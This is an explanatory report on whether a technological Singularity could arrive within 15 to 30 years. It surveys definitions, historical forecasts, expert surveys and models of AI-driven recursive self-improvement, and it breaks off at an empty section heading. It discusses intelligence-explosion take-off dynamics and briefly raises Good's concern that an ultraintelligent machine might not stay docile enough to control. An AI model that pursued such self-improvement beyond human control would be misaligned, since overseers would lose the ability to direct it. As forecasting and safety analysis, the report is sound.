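# Is a Singularity within 15 to 30 years plausible, and which theoretical breakthroughs would have to come first?

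## What does it mean to say a Singularity could come in 15 to 30 years?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and technology changes faster than people can follow or direct. The claim at issue is that a Singularity could arrive within 15 to 30 years, but that major theoretical advances, in probability theory or some other foundation, would have to come first. Both parts of this claim need clearer definitions. Writers have used "Singularity" for quite different ideas, the dates meant by "15 to 30 years" depend on whether the claim was made in 2010 or 2026, and an advance that is necessary for one purpose can be useless for another.

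### The ideas that share the word

The word goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman machines.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism behind a Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback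 process the intelligence explosion. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that was a separate guess, because the argument doesn't fix a date. It also doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, so it does not show on its own that the process would accelerate rather than slow to a stop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument but focused on its consequences for forecasting. He described the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the arrival of humans among the animals, which mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection. Because people can try out plans in their heads, the result could not have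 been predicted by extrapolating from animal life. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from a computer program, a computer network that "wakes up", people closely coupled to machines, or improvements to human biology. But he insisted that it be superhuman, since otherwise there would only be a glut of new technology.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of a third idea, accelerating change. On this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so progress follows smooth exponential curves that can be extended to predict when a given invention will arrive. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024.

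Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI safety research organisation, separated each of these ideas into a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims (change accelerates, smarter minds would make the future very strange, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop) support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong form of Vinge's view is right, nobody can make predictions about that period at all. If the strong form of Good's is right, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress becomes faster than the old trend.

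This report uses "Singularity" as defined in the opening sentence, which is close to Vinge's core claim. Good's intelligence explosion is one way such a period might begin, and Kurzweil's curves are one way to guess when. We don't need to settle Vinge's strong claim, because someone can forecast when a Singularity will begin without knowing what would follow.

The choice of definition matters more than it used to, because several prominent people now say the Singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already under way, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. In the sense used here it has not begun, because machine intelligence does not yet far exceed human intelligence in all areas, though they may well be right that something has started to accelerate.

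### The milestones on the way

"Human-level AI" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters have split it into separate milestones. The most careful definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a small forecasting group. The table lists the milestones most relevant here, in rough order.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do |
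| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts in almost every kind of intellectual task |
| Superintelligence | AI greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field |
| Singularity | Machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, and technology changes faster than people can follow or direct |

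The order of the top two rows is the least certain, because a company could well build a system that excels at AI research (SAR) before it has one that can also handle everything else (AGI). For this reason, the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using "AGI" as a technical term and keeps it as a loose name for the whole set. The "AGI" forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) refer to TED-AI, which is considerably more capable than what many other people mean by "AGI". Two forecasters who both write "AGI by 2035" may therefore disagree by years about when the same kind of system will arrive.

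Under the group's definitions, a SAR placed in a present-day AI company must be able to do all the coding, and to choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's staff would if every researcher were as skilled as the best one. A TED-AI must be able to take over 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

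The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human, measured in standard deviations, is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the best practitioner in a field is one in a million, that person is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would be another 9.5 above that, at roughly 14.3. No human population that could ever exist would contain such a person. A scale based on differences between people may no longer measure anything that far out, but the definition at least rules out calling a system superintelligent because it is slightly better than an expert.

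It also leaves open what the superiority consists of. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would produce any human insight in a thousand years of thought.

The last step in the table, from superintelligence to the Singularity, is a change in the world rather than in a system's abilities. It could take some time, because people or machines may first have to build the laboratories and factories that turn ideas into new technology.

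A timeline is a forecast of when one of these milestones arrives, best given as a probability distribution over dates. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question. If AGI arrives in 2030 and take-off lasts 18 years, superintelligence comes in 2048. If AGI arrives in 2047 and take-off lasts one year, superintelligence also comes in 2048, but the world has had almost no time to prepare. In simulations by the AI Futures Project, some take-offs last only months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power becomes available. Faster take-offs tend to go with earlier dates in these simulations, because the assumptions that make AI good at speeding up research hasten progress both before and after the milestone.

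### Fifteen to thirty years from when?

Vinge gave his forecast in calendar years to avoid the ambiguity of relative dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In the abstract of his essay, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would become possible "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023, but the dated forecast still has several years to go.

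A span of 15 to 30 years runs from 2025 to 2040 if counted from 2010, and from late 2041 to late 2056 if counted from December 2026. These windows do not overlap, so anyone who repeats the 2010 sentence today is making a new claim. Kurzweil's 2045 falls only in the later window.

The phrase "within 15 to 30 years" is also ambiguous. Some people will read it as a ceiling (by 2056 at the latest) and others as a window (after 2041 but before 2056). If F(t) is the probability that the Singularity has begun by year t, the ceiling is a claim about F(2056) and the window is a claim about F(2056) − F(2041). Someone who gives 70% to a Singularity before late 2041 must give the ceiling at least 70% and the window at most 30%. In 2010 it was bold to say that the wait might be as short as 15 years. Many forecasters now expect a shorter wait, so the claim that it might take as long as 15 years is the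 one that needs defending.

In a 2010 online argument among members of a forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, a doubter who worked in pure mathematics asked why virtually all mainstream scientists were "apparently oblivious" to the prospect of AGI within 15 years if it was reasonable to consider it fairly likely. The doubter argued that scientists weren't acting as if they expected AGI that soon, and put the probability that they had missed something so striking at about 5%.

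One person who replied asked whether anybody had polled the scientists, and nobody had. Another thought 15 years was too remote to change how people behave. If so, their behaviour is poor evidence of what they believe. In the best reply, a participant argued that even if the median estimate for AGI was 2050, the chance of its coming within 15 years could still be large enough to act on, and that a 15% chance of a sudden take-off before 2020 is very different from a 0.5% chance.

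The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread around that date. In December 2025, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. So the passing of 2025 without a superhuman AI settles little about the argument of 2010, since an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen.

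### What "needed first" can mean

The doubter of 2010 clarified that "way out of reach" meant AGI was beyond the capacity of all researchers at the time, who lacked even concrete directions to work in. The doubter still thought it quite possible that AGI was "just 50 years away", and cited the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* gave as the main reason for not worrying about the Singularity that there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions" nobody could yet answer. The distance here is a number of missing ideas, and converting it into years requires an assumption about how fast ideas arrive.

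Here, a theoretical breakthrough means a new concept, formal framework or theorem that explains how some part of intelligence can work. One example would be a satisfactory account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as whether an unproved theorem is true. An algorithmic advance is a method that makes AI systems better or more efficient in practice, whether or not anyone can explain why. Algorithmic advances directly increase effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so ten times the computing power and three times the efficiency make thirty times the effective compute. A theorem does not increase effective compute until somebody turns it into a method. People who say that AI "needs breakthroughs" often do not say which kind they mean, although steady progress in one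 kind is not evidence about progress in the other.

Even theoretical breakthroughs can be "needed" in more than one sense. One is that the system could not be built at all without the theory. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, although he also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Some of the forum's participants disagreed. One proposed skipping most of the science by giving brain-like networks enough computing power, setting them increasingly difficult puzzles in a virtual world, and letting an evolutionary search find something intelligent. Another replied that cryptographers can easily construct problems that no realistic amount of hardware will solve, so computing power cannot always replace insight. That is true, but it does not show whether intelligence is such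 a problem.

A theory might instead be needed to understand a system that already works. Vinge imagined researchers building the machine before they could explain it, if they ever could. The decisive moment would surprise them, and they would protest that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

Or a theory might be needed to make the system safe. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A machine that isn't that docile is no harder to build than one that is, and may be easier.

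Conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened, makes the difference between these senses exact. Forecasts of the Singularity often use it. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimated the odds by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. For each probability, he used ranges that a reasonable sceptic or a reasonable enthusiast might accept. The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments slow it down.

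For the present claim, let S be a Singularity by 2056 and B the required breakthrough by the same date. Then

P(S) = P(B) × P(S given B) + P(no B) × P(S given no B).

If the breakthrough is needed to build the system, the chance of a Singularity without it is zero. If the breakthrough has a 60% chance of happening, and a Singularity has a 50% chance of following it, the overall chance of a Singularity is then 30%. If the breakthrough is needed only for understanding or for safety, the chance of a Singularity without it can be well above zero. If that chance is 25%, for example, the overall chance rises to 40%, which includes a 10% chance that the Singularity arrives without the breakthrough.

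## Why did people expect a Singularity within decades before large language models, and how did their forecasts fare?

Long before large language models, many people expected human-level AI, and a Singularity soon after it, within a few decades. Their forecasts involved the same disagreement as the present claim, over what AI still needed, though they are no use for setting a date in 2026. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". His student Hans Moravec, a roboticist, thought the computers were hopelessly slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traced this conviction to the early 1970s, when the laboratory's mainframe could not handle even simple stereo vision in real time.

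### Reading a date off the price of computing

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extended the price trend of computing to find the year when a cheap computer would match it. He started from the retina because engineers had written programs that did roughly the same job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

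Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

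The date follows from the price trend. Around 1998 an ordinary computer managed about 500 MIPS. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* gives the example of a $1,600 Apple laptop. Going from 500 MIPS to the brain's estimated 100 million is a factor of 200,000, or about 17.6 doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At 18 months per doubling, a home computer would match the brain in 2024. At 12 months it would do so around 2016, and at two years in 2033. Moravec himself predicted "before 2030".

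This argument is appealing partly because a bad estimate changes the forecast only slightly. If the brain needs ten times more computing than Moravec thought, the date slips by only five years at the 18-month doubling rate. This tolerance for error mattered because his estimate had already risen from 10^12 operations per second in 1974 to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s.

Kurzweil used larger numbers and a steeper curve. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second if a machine only has to reproduce what each region does, and 10^19 if it has to simulate the details of every neuron and connection. He fitted the price data of the twentieth century with a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially:

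calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula reaches 10^16, one brain, in about 2023. It reaches 10^26, which is ten billion brains, in about 2049.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity rests on a further argument, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, each year's new machines would add a billion times that, which Kurzweil judged disruptive enough to count as a Singularity. AI Impacts could find no reason why a Singularity should require a billion times human capacity rather than the parity projected for the early 2030s.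 I think this is the main weakness of the 2045 date, because even someone who accepts every hardware figure could move it by a decade in either direction by choosing a different multiple.

### The brain as proof that the software exists

Fast computers would also need software that could think. People who expected a Singularity usually argued that a workable design exists because brains are physical objects that think, and evolution produced them without understanding anything. If researchers could not invent a design, they could copy the brain's. In the 2010 forum argument, one participant gave this as the biggest reason for thinking that the software problem would be manageable. Another replied that copying a brain without understanding it would take scanning technology far beyond anything available.

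Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and relied on neuroscience to supply the software. He pointed out that brain-scanning resolution and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year. But as AI Impacts noted, he never used these trends to estimate how many years the software would take, so he had no particular grounds for expecting it to be ready when the hardware was.

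Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished grind, meaning progress that comes from plenty of work and money, from insight. Project managers can predict grind tolerably well, and Moore's law is a large-scale example of it. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem in number theory, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. A forecast that infers AI from Moore's law treats AI as pure grind, and it is valid only if its author has shown that no new insights are needed. Most authors did not show this. Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few cases where someone had done so convincingly.

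So the existence proof shows that human-level AI is possible and that the software for it can be found, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

### Can a biological comparison fix a date at all?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the brain's computing power can't tell us when AGI will arrive. On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge would need. Forecasters can chart the growth in computing power, but they have only a vague idea of how knowledge is progressing and almost no information about how far it reduces the computing power needed. The brain supplies just one example of that relationship. Someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses, because evolution's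 designs are wasteful, while someone who didn't might need vastly more.

He used Moravec as a cautionary example, claiming that Moravec had predicted strong AI for around 2010. Several readers objected. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of strong AI somewhere between those years, with wide error bars. Another reader found a heading in the same book that read "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028.

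Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave the more substantial reply. He said computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so forecasters who give one input most of their attention should choose computing power. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy asked in return whether any amount of scaling would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched patterns in the user's typing, compete with GPT-3, which it obviously would not.

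Christiano's figures for computer chess show why both of them are partly right. Someone using modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of a thousand, which makes hardware look like the bigger cause of progress. But software looks much more important if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old programs hardly improve beyond a certain point however much hardware they get. New algorithms seem to matter largely because they can use computing power that would be wasted on the old ones.

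I think this makes Yudkowsky right about dates and Shulman right about causes. Cheap computing can be the main driver of AI progress even if nobody can say how much of it will be enough.

### Legg's forecast and Aaronson's doubts

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made the most precise of the early forecasts. For a decade he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he tried to quantify that prediction. His most likely year was 2025, his mean was 2028, and he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036.

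Legg used the hardware trend differently from Moravec. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. The remaining question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and he thought researchers already had useful hints from neuroscience. The brain seemed to use a kind of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that computer scientists already understood. He thought the cortex was the hard part, but guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) or something similar would be powerful enough to do its job.

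Shulman objected in the comments that people with comparable expertise disagreed, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, and that Legg could not be 90% sure of an 18-year window without a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted they might be a biased sample. He later gave more weight to late dates. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which left 10% for dates after 2050. He had previously left about 5% for dates after 2036.

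Aaronson took the opposite view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He based it on the unanswered prerequisite questions and on his own time in AI research, which had given him the impression of an exciting field with a very long way to go. Forced to guess, he said human-level AI looked like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity would come before 2045, or even 2300.

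Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was treating ignorance as knowledge. He argued that a problem feels hard to anyone who can't solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. His example was heavier-than-air flight, which people had thought was fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. This is a good objection to "centuries or millennia", but it applies equally to Legg's narrow window. If nobody can tell how far away the missing ideas are, a forecast should give a fair amount of probability to both early and late dates.

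### Did forecasters choose dates to suit themselves?

Some people also suspected that forecasters chose dates they hoped to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. She didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, the magazine editor who turned her observation into the Maes–Garreau law, charted Singularity predictions for The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. In half the cases, the predicted date fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because under that assumption a thirty-year-old could choose almost any date in the next seventy years and still expect to be alive.

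Armstrong and Sotala tested a sharper version of the Maes-Garreau law. Out of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of those, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* ran a different test on a later version of the data. If people put AI at the end of their own lives, the young should predict much longer waits than the old, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. The law may still hold for uploading or for the Singularity itself, because these could save someone from dying, while human-level AI alone might not.

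The same data did support another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of the predictions gave a wait of 16 to 25 years, and reported that experts did no differently from non-experts or from people whose dates had already passed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the spreadsheet column they had used recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it, so that Kurzweil and Moravec appeared on both sides. Armstrong then redid the analysis with better categories:

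| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. People who work on AGI may be optimistic because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. A forecast of 15 to 30 years overlaps with a range that people have favoured since the 1950s. That is a reason to ask for an argument behind the forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

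### What the surveys found

Surveys partly avoid the selection bias in public predictions, which come only from people who want to make them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace led larger surveys of researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI |
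|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic, because the two surveys covered different populations and used different definitions. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Grace's team used a much higher standard, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

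The survey's wording stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, and the median forecast hardly moved despite the arrival of GPT-3. The median then fell by 13 years in a single year, during which ChatGPT came out. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander credited the 352 respondents of 2016 with foresight that most journalists and technology leaders lacked, and said he would be in awe of them if not for the second survey.

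The answers also depended heavily on how the question was framed. When Grace's team asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be fully automatable, the 2023 median was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the median for tasks. The two questions are so similar that no fact about AI can account for the gap. These medians are better evidence of how researchers' mood changed than of when AI will be able to automate all work.

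Individual answers varied just as much. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* (2011), Littman, a specialist in reinforcement learning then at Rutgers University, gave a 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. He saw human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right and each adding little on its own. He also doubted that a machine could improve itself quickly by introspection, because it would have to test things in the real world. Legg, who worked in the same field, answered the same questions that year, and their medians were 34 years apart.

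### How the forecasts look from 2026

We can now check the hardware predictions, and Moravec's were remarkably good. The supercomputer he expected before 2010 existed by 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card, the RTX 4090, that performs about 80 trillion standard calculations per second, close to the 100 trillion he expected a home computer to reach before 2030. Kurzweil predicted 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2023, which was too optimistic by a factor of about 200, or perhaps 25 if we count the low-precision arithmetic that AI can use. The supercomputer Legg predicted arrived in 2022, two years late.

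Moravec was also right about why hardware mattered. He attributed the disappointments of early AI to researchers' computers, which had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and he expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers became more powerful. He foresaw that large computers would do the training and that companies would then copy the results into smaller machines.

Yet he thought AI would have to wait until brain-sized computers cost about $1,000, because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were so plentiful. He didn't take into account that copying a trained system can spread the cost of training over millions of users. AI did not have to wait for the price to fall, and OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4.

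The brain estimates did not mark a threshold either. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so on Moravec's figure a brain performs about 10^23 operations while growing up. OpenAI used three times that in 2020 to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near human-level. Kurzweil's lower figure gives 10^25, which the largest training runs passed around 2023, and his higher one gives 10^28. A range that wide could suggest the 2020s or 2030s as a period to watch, but not a particular year. Nobody copied the brain. The software could be found, as the existence proof implied, but researchers found it mostly by training ever larger networks.

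Most of the dates forecast for human-level AI haven't arrived yet, so any verdict on them is provisional. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not in the twentieth century, which was too early. Legg's most likely year, 2025, passed without a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work, but his median of 2028 is still ahead. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he has kept that date but now uses it for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI three to six years later.

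Aaronson's forecast of centuries looks far too long. The questions he thought had to be answered first may still be open, but AI has come a long way without the answers. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. When the interviewer asked Littman for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested "Slightly subhuman intelligence?" His dates look late too, though he could still be right.

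## How could AI that does AI research bring on a Singularity quickly?

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated trends that human engineers had kept going. If AI systems take over the research, those trends could steepen, because the better algorithms they find would make them better at research. This is Good's intelligence explosion applied to software, and it is the main argument for expecting a Singularity within a few years of human-level AI.

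In one round of this loop, a company's AI systems propose changes to how it trains its models, write the code and run experiments to see which changes help. The company then trains its next model with the changes that worked. Because the new methods are more efficient, the same chips can support either a more capable AI researcher or more copies of one as good as the last, and these systems begin the next round. The company doesn't have to wait for new chips, so a round might take months, whereas developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

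### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Good's argument left open how large each improvement would be, and a model with two parameters shows why that matters. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed quantity of computing power. When S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies its research output by 2^a. The exponent a measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and it falls below 1 if the researchers duplicate one another's work. But the company has also used up the easiest improvements, so a given amount of research now yields a percentage gain 2^b times smaller. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Together these give

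growth rate of S = k × S^(a−b),

where k is a constant. The philosopher Toby Ord traces this equation to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Jones had human researchers in mind. Tom Davidson, who studies AI take-off at the research group Forethought, and his colleagues replaced them with AI researchers whose number rises with S, and that closes the loop.

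Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months and a − b is 0.5. The growth rate is then 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as high after the doubling as before it, so the next doubling takes 0.71 of the time, or 8.5 months. The one after that takes 6 months. The total for all the doublings to come is

12 × (1 + 0.707 + 0.5 + …) = 12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months.

Under this equation, S doubles infinitely many times within 41 months, so it grows without bound. If a − b is −0.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last.

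| a − b | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 48 months | 75 years |

The threshold is where a equals b. Forecasters often use the ratio r = a/b, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. The loop speeds up if r is above 1. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, since each improvement can still be harder to find than the last.

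A loop below the threshold can still produce a burst of progress. If automation made research ten times faster overnight, every entry in the bottom row would be divided by ten. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take about 13 months, although each would take longer than the one before. So a sudden speed-up in AI research doesn't by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

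### How short can a round be?

In the example with unbounded growth, the twentieth doubling would take about half a day. Nobody can design, train and test a large model that quickly, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has any fixed minimum, growth can be faster than exponential for a while but can't become infinite by a finite date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity.

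A minimum time per round doesn't have to make the process slow. Suppose no round can take less than a month and each round doubles software efficiency, S, at most once. The eight doublings before this limit starts to matter would take about 38 months and make software 256 times as efficient. After that, one doubling a month would still be a 4,096-fold gain each year. Ord thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, go through a period of rising growth rates, reach exponential growth at machine speed, and then level off as it approached some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the chips, the training data or the limits of neural networks, and might be far below the best possible intelligence.

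### Experiments need computing power

The simple model leaves out the large amount of computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed while the AI workforce grows a thousandfold, each AI researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments.

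How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists usually describe the trade-off with one of two formulas. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, research output is L^s × K^(1−s), where L is labour, K is computing power and s is the weight on labour. More labour always helps, though by less and less, and there is no upper limit. The more general formula, known as CES (constant elasticity of substitution), is, with equal weights,

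research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, labour is a poor substitute for computing power, and output has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson uses an example with ρ = −0.2 and finds that an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The equal-weights formula gives nearly the same figure, 2^5 = 32. The table compares the two formulas with computing power held fixed.

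| Effective labour | Research output, Cobb–Douglas (equal weights) | Research output, poor substitution (ρ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times |

The formulas give nearly the same result at ten times the labour, so a company that has raised its researchers' productivity tenfold can't yet tell which one its future progress will follow. Even the ceiling, a thirtyfold speed-up, would bring two and a half years of software progress every month for as long as it lasted.

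The bottleneck also raises the threshold for the loop to speed up. Under Cobb–Douglas, a shrinks to s × a, where s is the weight on labour, because AI multiplies only the labour. A loop with a = 1 and b = 0.5 speeds up if labour is the only input, holds its pace if labour has half the weight, and slows down if labour has a third. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, its weight falls as it becomes abundant, so the loop must eventually slow unless the company gets more chips.

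Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour and computing power can replace each other by looking at how AI companies divided their spending between the two as prices changed. They are good substitutes in the baseline model but poor ones in a version that looks at experiments near the scale of the largest models. Whether labour can replace computing power therefore seems to depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and we can't tell that from the spending data.

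### Estimates of the parameters

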